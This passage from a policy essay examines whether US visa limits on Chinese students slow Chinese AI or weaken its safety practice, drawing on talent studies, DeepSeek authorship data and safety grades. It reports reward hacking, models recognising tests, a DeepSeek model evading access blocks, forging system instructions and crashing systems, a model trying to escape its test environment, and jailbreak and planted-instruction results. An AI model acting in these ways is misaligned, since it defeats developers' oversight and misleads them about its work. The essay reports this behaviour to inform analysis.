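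The timing of the delay would also be odd, because Lin would not finish her doctorate until the early 2030s and Amodei is worried about the next 6–12 months. A visa rule based on her university would apply equally to students who want to build larger models and those who want to find the models' failures. If it keeps both out, the US would lose safety researchers as well as capabilities researchers.

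### Who has spoken about visas

Very few people have discussed these visa rules from the standpoint of AI safety. Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board and has long worked on AI risk, comes closest to doing so. She criticized the 2025 revocations, arguing that they would disrupt the flow of talent to the United States. But her concern was who wins the competition with China, and she did not say that the revocations would make Chinese AI less safe.

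The Institute for Progress opposes the OPT fees for similar reasons. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, reacted rather favourably to the $100,000 H-1B fee when Trump announced it. He told CNBC in September 2025 that the country needed the smartest people and that he liked the idea of a simpler process with financial incentives. His remarks concerned recruitment and did not address alignment.

Amodei's June essay covers regulation, tax, medicine, civil liberties and foreign policy but doesn't mention visas or foreign students. Safety arguments about visas therefore have to be inferred mostly from general statements about exchange or the US lead, and those inferences are uncertain. In a May 2026 paper, for example, Anthropic urged the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up, but also supported talking to Chinese AI experts about safety. A company with both aims might welcome a Chinese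 safety researcher for a month's visit but hesitate to hire her.

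## Whether visa restrictions slow Chinese AI

Nobody appears to have directly measured whether US visa restrictions slow Chinese AI, but the closest evidence suggests any effect has been small. Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still at an American institution six years later. At DeepSeek, more than half of the researchers with known career histories have never worked or studied outside China. When relations between the two countries worsened after 2016, scientists in China did not clearly publish less. Almost all of this evidence reflects decisions people made before the measures of 2025 and 2026, so it is a weak guide to what those measures will do.

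### Fewer students, but mostly undergraduates

The number of Chinese students in the United States fell by 4.3% in 2025/26, according to Higher Ed Dive, citing *Open Doors*, the annual count by the Institute of International Education and the State Department. It was the sixth yearly fall in a row. The total is now nearly a third below its 2019/20 peak of about 372,500, according to *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

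Undergraduates, whom Proclamation 10043 of 2020 exempts, account for more than 60% of the drop in Chinese students in the US. Their number has halved since its peak, while the number of Chinese graduate students has fallen by about 17%. The pandemic, the rising cost of an American degree and better universities in China probably explain much of the decline, even though its timing seems to fit the proclamation.

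Graduate students matter more for AI research, and their number fell by 5% in the latest year. Childs reports that, across all countries, master's enrolment dropped by 22% while doctoral enrolment rose by 3%. If Chinese students followed that pattern, the doctoral programmes that train researchers like Lin have lost few Chinese students. But Chinese doctoral enrolment could have fallen while the total rose.

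The students who still come are also more likely to study subjects related to AI. In 2012/13, 29% of Chinese students in the United States were studying business and 11% mathematics or computer science. By 2025/26, the share in business had fallen to 11%, and the share in mathematics and computer science had risen to 23%, or roughly 59,000 students. The fall in the total therefore overstates how many potential AI researchers the United States has lost.

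There is little sign so far that Chinese graduates are leaving early. The number on OPT fell by only 1%, to 61,545. This is unsurprising because the OPT fees are still only a proposal. An autumn 2026 survey of 809 colleges found larger declines, of 15% in international graduate enrolment and 6% in OPT, but those figures cover all nationalities.

### Where leading AI researchers work

More leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced the education and employment of 10,280 of the 25,677 researchers with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They treated anyone with a first degree from a Chinese university as Chinese in origin, and compared the results with a similar study from 2022. Some of the underlying counts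 appear in a South Korean newspaper report on the study, Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled researchers: share working in China | 27% | 41% |
| All sampled researchers: share working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| All sampled researchers: share with a Chinese first degree | 46% | 57% |
| Those with a Chinese first degree: share working in China | 57% | 69% |
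| Those with a Chinese first degree: share working in the United States | 32% | 21% |

China's share of the researchers grew partly because its universities produced more of them, and partly because a larger share of those graduates worked in China. If only 57% of the graduates had worked in China in 2025, as in 2022, its share of all researchers would have reached about 34% instead of 41%. Each change therefore explains roughly half of the rise, and visa rules are mainly relevant to where graduates work.

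Ma and Yang think more Chinese researchers work at home because China's AI industry offers them more jobs and because tighter visa rules, including Proclamation 10043, make it harder to reach the United States. Both reasons are plausible, but the study does not separate their effects, and the additional jobs would have kept many researchers in China under any visa policy.

The United States also still attracts Chinese researchers. People with Chinese first degrees made up about 36% of the US-based researchers in 2025, up four percentage points from 2022. The share of Chinese graduates who went to the United States fell from 32% to 21% (last row of the table), but the number of graduates grew so much that they still became a larger part of the American workforce.

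Press accounts make one of the study's figures confusing. The Carnegie Endowment puts the 2025 balance of talent between the two countries at 30 to 1. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) explains this as one researcher in China making "the opposite journey" for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* describes a "reverse move from the United States to China". A reader could easily conclude that only one Chinese researcher goes home for every 30 who stay.

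The ratio does not count returnees. The Carnegie Endowment gives it for 2022 as 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China. If Lin moved from California to Beijing, she would count as a Chinese-origin researcher in China, just like a classmate who had never left. The ratio therefore shows that few Americans move to China, which has little bearing on whether Lin will return.

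The 69% figure also combines people who never left with people who came back, so it is not a return rate. It depends on who publishes, so a company that stops sharing its research disappears from the sample even if it is hiring. The career histories came from what researchers had entered on the website that NeurIPS uses for submissions (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Ma and Yang also used AI tools to process a much larger sample than the 2022 study had, so small differences between the two years may not mean much.

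### How many go home after training in America

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, came closer to measuring a return rate because they followed one group over time. They began with 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 had first degrees from Chinese universities and were studying or working at American institutions that year. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries.

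Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still doctoral students or postdocs. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* also found that 87% of leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated in any foreign country were still at an American institution in September 2022.

These figures are good evidence that established researchers rarely leave, but weaker evidence about new graduates. Because the sample included only 100 people, the 10% return rate could easily be 5% or 17% in the wider population. Many of the 100 had presumably decided to stay before 2019, and anyone who finished a master's degree and went home in 2017 was not in the sample. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified employers by where they were headquartered, so they would apparently have counted a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working at an American institution.

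More recent graduates may be returning more often. In its own count of more than 4,000 NeurIPS authors, *The Economist* found that the rate of return from abroad rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated that 30% of the AI researchers around them went back to China. The student's figure is one person's impression, and the 28% covers people returning from every country. For now, a 10% to 30% chance of returning seems a fair guess for someone in Lin's position, with the higher end more likely for a recent graduate.

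Senior academics in all fields are also leaving somewhat faster. Researchers at Princeton counted about 50 Chinese-origin academics who left tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities for China in the first half of 2025, on top of more than 850 since 2011 (Emarat Al Youm, *واشنطن تخشى خسارة سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي أمام بكين بسبب هجرة الكفاءات*, an Arabic version of a *Newsweek* article). The earlier departures average about 60 a year, so 50 in six months is a clear increase. But Rubio announced the visa revocations only a month before the period ended, so they can explain very little of the increase.

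Neither Carnegie study can yet show the effect of the 2025 and 2026 measures. Sheehan and Zhuang published their results in December 2025, less than three months after the $100,000 H-1B fee began. Everyone they followed was already at an American institution in 2019, so their method could not detect students refused visas. Most of the researchers in Ma and Yang's sample had chosen where to study or work several years earlier. A student refused a visa in summer 2025 might otherwise have finished a doctorate in 2030 or 2031, and the loss would not show fully in employment data until then.

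Ma and Yang's figures could reflect some of the effect of Proclamation 10043, because students it kept out in 2020 would have been finishing their doctorates around 2025. But by then Chinese AI companies were also hiring far more people than in 2020.

### How much DeepSeek depends on American training

Visa restrictions can slow Chinese AI only if American training adds a lot to what Chinese researchers could do without it. DeepSeek is a useful test because its models were among the first from China to come close to the best American ones.

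In April 2025, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart) examined the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, published the study and released an update in June 2026 that covered seven papers and 356 researchers. The update found career histories for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire careers at Chinese institutions and only 80 had ever had an American affiliation.

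In the original study, 24% of the authors had American ties, but 63% of those had spent only a year in the United States. A year as a visitor might give someone useful contacts and a few new techniques, but it is much less training than Lin's doctorate.

Refusing Lin a visa doesn't stop her from building advanced AI. She could earn a doctorate in Beijing and join DeepSeek, many of whose researchers studied only in China. China also has many other candidates. The Biden White House's *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) found that China produces more graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States at both bachelor's and doctoral level, and that its numbers are growing faster. It also found that the United States still produced a larger share of the very best researchers.

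Some evidence points the other way. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven DeepSeek papers had spent their whole careers in China. The other 21 had either been abroad or had incomplete records, so foreign experience may be more common in the core team than in the company as a whole. The 80 authors with American ties were also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

Citations cannot show how much of this success came from American training. American universities choose strong applicants, many of whom would have done well in China too. Papers with American co-authors may also attract more citations because more people know their authors. The Hoover study does not compare these 80 people with equally able ones who stayed in China, so it cannot measure what the training added.

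Johnston and Zegart conclude instead that American institutions train researchers who then leave. Among the DeepSeek authors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of those also returned. But all of these people worked on papers for a Chinese company, so one would expect most of them to live in China. A Chinese graduate who joined Google and stayed in California would not appear in the data. The 70.3% is therefore not an estimate of Lin's chance of returning, and it does not contradict the 10% in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample.

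### Yang Zhilin and Yao Shunyu

A low return rate would do little to reassure the United States if the few who returned mattered most. Sheehan and Zhuang describe their ten returnees as "very high-impact." Two founded companies, two took senior positions at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

The best known is Yang Zhilin. He graduated from Tsinghua University in 2015 and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers. In 2023 he returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, which has raised more than $1 billion and makes the Kimi models. Some American start-ups now build their products on Kimi.

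Yao Shunyu followed a similar path but worked in the US before leaving. He studied at Tsinghua and Princeton, joined OpenAI, and left in 2025 for Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. According to Emarat Al Youm, Tencent made him its chief AI scientist three months after he arrived.

Averages are misleading when a few people, like Yang and Yao, contribute much more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of every 100 researchers return and that each of them contributes five times as much as each of the 90 who stay. The returnees then do 36% of the work (50 of 140 units), although they are 10% of the researchers. A supporter of a broad student ban could argue that keeping out one future founder justifies refusing many other students.

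This argument assumes that refusing the founder a visa would have prevented his success. Yang had already graduated from Tsinghua when he went to Carnegie Mellon. Without his American doctorate, he might have founded a weaker company, or founded the same one several years earlier. Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago, someone who wanted to do the best AI research had to go to the United States, but that China now had many opportunities to do it. American training therefore probably mattered more to Yang than it would to a student applying today.

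Proclamation 10043, the existing entry restriction, would probably not have stopped either man, because Tsinghua is not among the eleven universities that CSET assumed it targets. A broad ban like Riley Moore's would have stopped both, along with the much larger number of Tsinghua graduates who now work for American companies and universities.

Yao's move is more relevant to stay measures. He took his OpenAI experience to a Chinese competitor, and a fee on graduates could cause others to do the same. No public evidence shows that visa trouble caused him to leave, and Sheehan and Zhuang point out that the reasons for any one return are "varied and often personal".

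### What happened when relations worsened

To estimate causal effects, studies compare people affected by US–China tensions with similar people who were not. The most detailed, *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), covers all of science and engineering. It uses the online CVs of 129,223 people who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019, with Chinese ethnicity inferred from names. It compares the change among ethnically Chinese people with the change among everyone else after 2016, when Trump's first campaign brought much harsher talk about China.

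Before 2016, the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enter an American doctoral programme. Since 24% of the whole sample studied in the United States, this was a relative fall of about 15%. Among ethnically Chinese students from top universities, the fall was 5.7 percentage points. American universities lost an estimated 5,760 or more Chinese doctoral students in four years.

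Most of the missing students appear to have gone to Britain and other English-speaking countries, where enrolment rose while enrolment in China did not. The calculation about Lin, however, assumed that a refused student stays in China. If she goes to Toronto instead, China does not keep her talent, but she may return later with training as good as she would have got in the United States.

The effect on people who had finished American degrees was smaller. In a second sample, of 50,890 graduates, the chance that an ethnically Chinese graduate's first job was in the United States fell by 3.6 percentage points, from about 85%.

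Flynn and colleagues studied how tensions with the United States affected science in China by comparing researchers there who had mostly cited American work with those who had mostly cited British work. If the tensions hurt Chinese science, the first group should have suffered more. Chinese scientists did cite American research less after 2016, especially the newest and most influential papers. But the researchers who had relied on American work published only 2.4% less than the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 1%.

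The damage was clearer in the United States. Ethnically Chinese researchers there became 8–11% less productive and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. On this evidence, the tensions hurt American science more than Chinese science, at least at first.

Flynn and colleagues attribute most of the change to fear and hostility rather than formal rules. The change began before the main policies and was larger in Republican-leaning states, even though visa policy is the same in every state. It also affected ethnically Chinese scientists with no professional ties to China. If they are right, Rubio's threat to revoke visas could discourage far more students than officials remove.

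These results have important limits as evidence about AI. The data end in 2019, before Proclamation 10043, and cover fields from agriculture to physics. People who post CVs online tend to publish more than those who don't. Paper counts also don't measure what a company like DeepSeek gains from a skilled engineer. The working paper had not been peer reviewed, and it warns that output in China could still decline if the trend after 2016 continued.

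In a 2023 paper, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that the average quality of Chinese researchers' publications fell after the Justice Department's China Initiative began if they had previously written papers with Americans, compared with similar researchers who had not. The effect was stronger for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated.

The two studies may be compatible. Flynn and colleagues studied scientists who read American research, while Aghion and colleagues studied scientists who worked with Americans. Losing a collaborator may do more harm than losing touch with a literature that remains available online. This lends some support to the idea that cutting personal contact can slow Chinese research. But the China Initiative mainly disrupted joint work between established scientists, so its effects are not direct evidence of what happens when a consulate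 refuses a student a visa.

Britta Glennon, one of Flynn's co-authors, has also studied what companies do when they cannot get H-1B visas. She compared American multinationals that depended heavily on the visa with those that did not, using the drop in the annual cap from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004 and the lotteries later that decade. The companies that lost access to workers hired more people abroad, particularly in China, India and Canada.

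For Lin, this would mean keeping her American employer but moving to its Beijing office, where Chinese competitors could recruit her more easily. But the companies Glennon studied were not AI developers, and her evidence is mostly from the 2000s. An American AI company would now have good reasons to choose Toronto or London instead, because it could not easily send its most powerful chips to China.

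### Chips as a tighter limit

Chinese AI companies appear to worry much more about computing power than about American visas. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. Many Chinese companies responded by renting computing power from data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. In November 2026, Washington said data centres would need a US licence to rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese clients, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

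Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, said the chip rules and American efforts against distillation amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Zhang Yi, who runs a technology research firm, expected acute pressure on the training of large models. Companies that build AI into their products have noticed little change, because few of them train their own models.

A chip rule can affect every large Chinese developer within weeks, while a visa refusal affects one person, who might not have contributed much for another six years and might never have returned to China. Even if CSET is right that Proclamation 10043 stops 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, most of them would not have worked on AI.

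China can weaken restrictions on both chips and people by developing substitutes. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba says it is using its own chips for the next version of its Qwen models. But chips are probably harder to replace, because China already has many capable AI graduates, while its developers preferred Nvidia's chips for training until recently.

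The chip shortage caused by export controls also affects how much returning researchers can contribute, though it doesn't make every researcher's return less important. Lin might achieve less in Beijing if she had to wait weeks for enough computing power to run an experiment. But if she specialised in training good models with fewer chips, she might be more valuable there than in California.

### China's own efforts to keep researchers

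Over the past two years, China has introduced a visa for foreign scientists and offered large research grants to attract and keep researchers, the Straits Times reports. Few foreigners have come. Ma and Yang found only 118 researchers in their sample who worked in China after taking a first degree elsewhere, compared with 1,847 who had left China.

Chinese companies have had more success recruiting Chinese graduates. Ma said in an interview that these companies' pay had come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, according to *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), published by the Greek technology site InfoCom. Stan adds that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to stop them leaving. Such offers would draw some graduates home even if the United States had no visa restrictions.

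Beijing can also stop some people from leaving. InfoCom reports that new rules let the authorities bar Chinese citizens from going abroad for months or years if they break export controls in a way that threatens the country's industrial or technological security. As described, the rules would not stop a new graduate like Lin from enrolling at an American university. They are more likely to affect an experienced engineer who wants to take a Chinese company's technology to a foreign employer.

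The exit rules could still influence Lin's choice at the end of her doctorate. If she takes a job in Beijing and later wants to return to California, she may need China's permission to leave as well as an American visa. That might persuade her to stay in the United States while she can. If an American fee forces her out anyway, the same rules could make it harder for her to come back.

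## Whether alignment practice depends on people moving

Alignment methods have reached Chinese developers through papers and code. It is less clear how much alignment practice has reached them, or whether people had to bring it. Studies of other sciences suggest that some laboratory skills spread mainly when people move, but there is no public evidence that a returnee has improved a Chinese developer's safety work. Most weaknesses in that work also seem to result more from weak incentives than from missing know-how.

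### What a developer can get from a paper

Suppose Lin never left China and now works for a Chinese AI company that wants to train a chatbot on human feedback. Her team can follow *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper in which Long Ouyang and colleagues described how OpenAI did it.

OpenAI began with a model that could continue text but often didn't do what the user wanted. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those answers. The model then produced four to nine answers for each request in a new set, and the contractors ranked them.

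The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer *y* to a request *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

A lead of two points means about an 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

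In the last stage, the researchers adjusted the chatbot to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)].

Here *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer *y*, and *π*₀(*y*|*x*) is that probability before this stage. The second term penalizes the chatbot for drifting from its starting point, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the chatbot might learn strange answers that the reward model scores highly but no person would like.

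The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained with this method to those of a model more than a hundred times larger trained without it.

Lin's team can get nearly all of this without meeting anyone from OpenAI. The paper gives the formulas, the name of the algorithm and the number of requests used at each stage. OpenAI kept most of its data private, but Anthropic released about 170,000 human comparisons in 2022, and free software now runs every step.

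### What the paper leaves out

Contractors need guidance on what makes one answer better than another. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, one contractor may prefer a refusal and another a clear warning. OpenAI published extracts from its instructions, but it revised the instructions during the project, and its staff answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room that Lin's team will never see. Even with this help, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

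Companies have since published more of this guidance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of experts grade AI companies, credits Anthropic with releasing detailed specifications of how its models should behave. Lin could adapt these for her own labellers, although she would still have to decide how to handle cases they don't cover.

A harder problem is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* cites a 2016 example from OpenAI. An agent playing a boat-racing game earned points by hitting targets, so it circled a lagoon hitting the same three and never finished the race.

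Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the same problem in chatbots in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained chatbots to score well on the smaller ones. The chatbots' scores from the smaller models kept rising, but their scores from the large model rose at first and then fell, because the chatbots had begun to exploit the smaller models' mistakes.

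Lin can learn from this experiment that she should expect a decline, but not when it will begin in her own model. She has no perfect judge to consult, so somebody on her team has to read the chatbot's answers and notice when a rising score no longer means better answers.

Evaluations need similar judgment. A model that shows no dangerous knowledge in a test may lack it, or it may have recognised the test, or the testers may have prompted it poorly. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out the worst a model can do, and the Future of Life Institute grades companies on it separately from whether they run the tests.

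The OpenAI paper does not cover how to stop a release. Several companies say in published safety frameworks when they would delay a model, but the Institute's reviewers found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and a clear decision-maker. The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. An outsider could not learn from the frameworks what evidence persuades managers to miss a launch date.

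Lin could learn some of these unwritten skills during an American doctorate, but she would need to work at a frontier AI company to learn the rest.

| Skill | What a doctoral student could learn | What probably takes a job at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding labellers | Writing instructions for a small study and seeing where people disagree | Keeping a huge number of judgments consistent while the product changes |
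| Noticing reward hacking | Recognising common forms of it in small models | Finding it in powerful agents that work for hours with access to tools |
| Judging an evaluation | Designing tests, attacking public models and distrusting a clean result | Testing unreleased models with their safeguards switched off |
| Stopping a release | Very little | Watching colleagues delay a launch, or fail to |

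The division is approximate, since many doctoral students spend a summer at an AI company and some university researchers test models before release. But it suggests that a student refused a visa at twenty-two mainly misses out on the skills in the middle column, while a graduate who goes home after three years at OpenAI or Anthropic may take home all the skills in the table.

### Skills that travelled with people

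The best-known evidence that written instructions can fail comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. In the early 1970s he interviewed scientists at British laboratories who were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970.

Collins reported in "The TEA Set" (1974) that nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone. The scientists who succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had built one. Contact with a go-between who understood the design but had never made it work was not enough, and even contact with an experienced builder did not guarantee success. Some builders could not have listed every important detail of their own machine because they did not know which ones were important.

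Collins later described a longer delay. Physicists in Moscow had measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, and for about twenty years Western laboratories could not match their result. A group in Glasgow did so in 1999, after British and Russian scientists had spent time in each other's laboratories.

Both cases involve only a few laboratories and delicate equipment. AI is easier to transfer, because a Chinese engineer who downloads a model and its training code gets something closer to the laser itself than to a description of it. That probably makes personal contact less important for building AI systems than it was in 1974.

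The comparison may be too optimistic when it comes to testing models. A physicist whose laser doesn't work knows that something is wrong, but if Lin's team tests a model badly, it gets a reassuring result and may never discover the mistake. A team can therefore lack alignment practice without knowing it, and will have little reason to look for someone who could help.

Collins's point about go-betweens also applies to universities. A professor who has never worked on releasing a frontier model can teach Lin about release decisions only at second hand. But British laboratories that had built the laser could help others build it, so a country may need only a few people to bring in a skill. DeepSeek alone already has dozens of researchers with some American experience.

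To study what happens to scientists who have to go home, the economists Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie compared foreign Fulbright scholars who had earned American doctorates with similar foreign graduates who were free to stay (*How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, 2016). The US government's Fulbright programme brings foreign students to American universities on J visas and normally requires them to spend two years in their home country before they can settle in the United States. The comparison is useful because this rule, rather than talent or preference, caused many of the scholars to leave.

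Scientists who afterwards went to poor countries published much less and were cited less, while those who went to rich countries did about as well as they would have in the United States. China is not especially rich per person, but its AI laboratories are strong, so Lin could probably keep using her training there. These results do not show whether her colleagues would learn from her, because they cover only the scientists' own output.

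In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger examined a much larger break. The First World War divided scientists into hostile camps, and Allied scientists then boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until the mid-1920s. Journals from the other side arrived late or not at all, and conferences excluded scientists from the defeated countries.

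The three economists compared scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from abroad with those in fields that had relied on it from home. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. The damage was twice as large for scientists who had depended on the best 1% of research as for those who had depended on the best 3%.

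The war stopped the movement of both papers and people, so the study cannot show which loss did the harm. Visa rules stop only people. American papers have stayed available, which may be why Flynn and colleagues, using a similar comparison, found no clear fall in output in China after 2016. But if the most valuable knowledge about testing frontier models stays inside a few American companies, Chinese safety researchers are closer to the position of the scientists cut off in 1914, because they can read about last year's methods but can't learn the judgment needed to test current models.

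In June 2026 Li Yaqi, who researches US–China AI governance at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, told CNA that visa limits, export controls and travel scrutiny stop "the tacit layer" from moving (*The new frontier in the US-China AI race*). Li meant knowledge that papers and public datasets do not convey well, such as research instincts, management habits and laboratory culture. Li expects leading researchers and founders to keep crossing borders, but students and mid-career engineers to find it harder.

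Li also warned that each side would become less able to understand how the other works. This matters for safety because an American company that misjudges how carefully its Chinese rivals test their models may rush its own tests. But Li was speaking about technology in general and gave no example of safety skills that had stopped moving between the two countries. The warning is an informed prediction that needs to be checked against what Chinese developers do.

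### The safety record of Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute published its latest grades in July 2026, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell and the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. The overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
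| Anthropic (US) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| Meta (US) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI (US) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Z.ai and DeepSeek both scored below the D they each received in the previous edition. All three Chinese companies failed on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's, but so did Meta, xAI and Mistral. No company earned more than a D+ in that category.

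Low grades partly reflect secrecy. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the Institute's survey, and companies get little credit for tests they don't publish. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked only at disclosure. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by launch.

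That count is also hard to interpret, because hundreds of the releases may have been small variants that few companies anywhere would test separately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. A more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, all three of the dangers that most worry safety researchers.

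NIST, the US standards agency, says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. In September 2025, CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models. When tested with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, the safest of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

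CAISI is not a neutral judge, because its job includes protecting American leadership in AI, but other laboratories can rerun such tests on models that anyone can download. Much of its work on China concerns subjects other than safety. In November 2025, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Yang Zhilin's company Moonshot, for capabilities and for "CCP alignment", which means agreement with the Communist Party's positions, not alignment in the sense safety researchers use. In April 2026, it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities to be about eight months behind those of the best models (CAISI, 2026).

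In the newest government test, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 failed in all 41 attempts to take control of the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. The agencies had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the test does not show whether those safeguards would have worked better.

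The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds its own models, is the best counterexample to a poor record. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, along with test results that AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes as building on "global best practices". The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may deploy green-zone models with routine monitoring. They should add safeguards to yellow-zone models and control who uses them, and they should suspend development or deployment of red-zone models.

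The laboratory's accompanying technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and self-replication. None of the models the laboratory tested reached the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation. For most models, the laboratory also could not rule out the yellow zone on biological and chemical risks.

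Lin's managers could therefore read a rule for when to stop a release, published in Chinese by a Chinese institution. Few companies seem to have adopted a rule like this. AI Frontiers observed in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, shows that the record is still changing. Concordia published its annual report on Chinese AI safety in July 2026 and also runs a platform that monitors dangerous capabilities and safeguards. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform began with 15 leading developers from several countries and covers cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as loss of control. Concordia reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety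 against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. These trends describe developers generally, so they are not evidence of a failing specific to Chinese developers.

### Know-how or incentives

Chinese developers seem able to do difficult alignment work when it helps their products. Moonshot, Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all published accounts of agents misbehaving in training or tests. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found DeepSeek the most forthcoming. DeepSeek's model reached the code-sharing site GitHub even though the company had tried to block its access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems.

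Spotting this kind of cheating is a large part of alignment practice. A June 2026 paper by Alibaba's Qwen team on training coding agents concludes that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched". In September another Alibaba group compared its newest model with rivals from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment to look for answers. This work shows that Chinese teams can find failures that they could not have learned to find from the 2022 OpenAI paper, though it doesn't prove that they test as well as American teams.

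Companies have a commercial reason to do alignment work, since customers won't pay for a coding agent that fakes its results. They have much less reason to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm would fall on other people.

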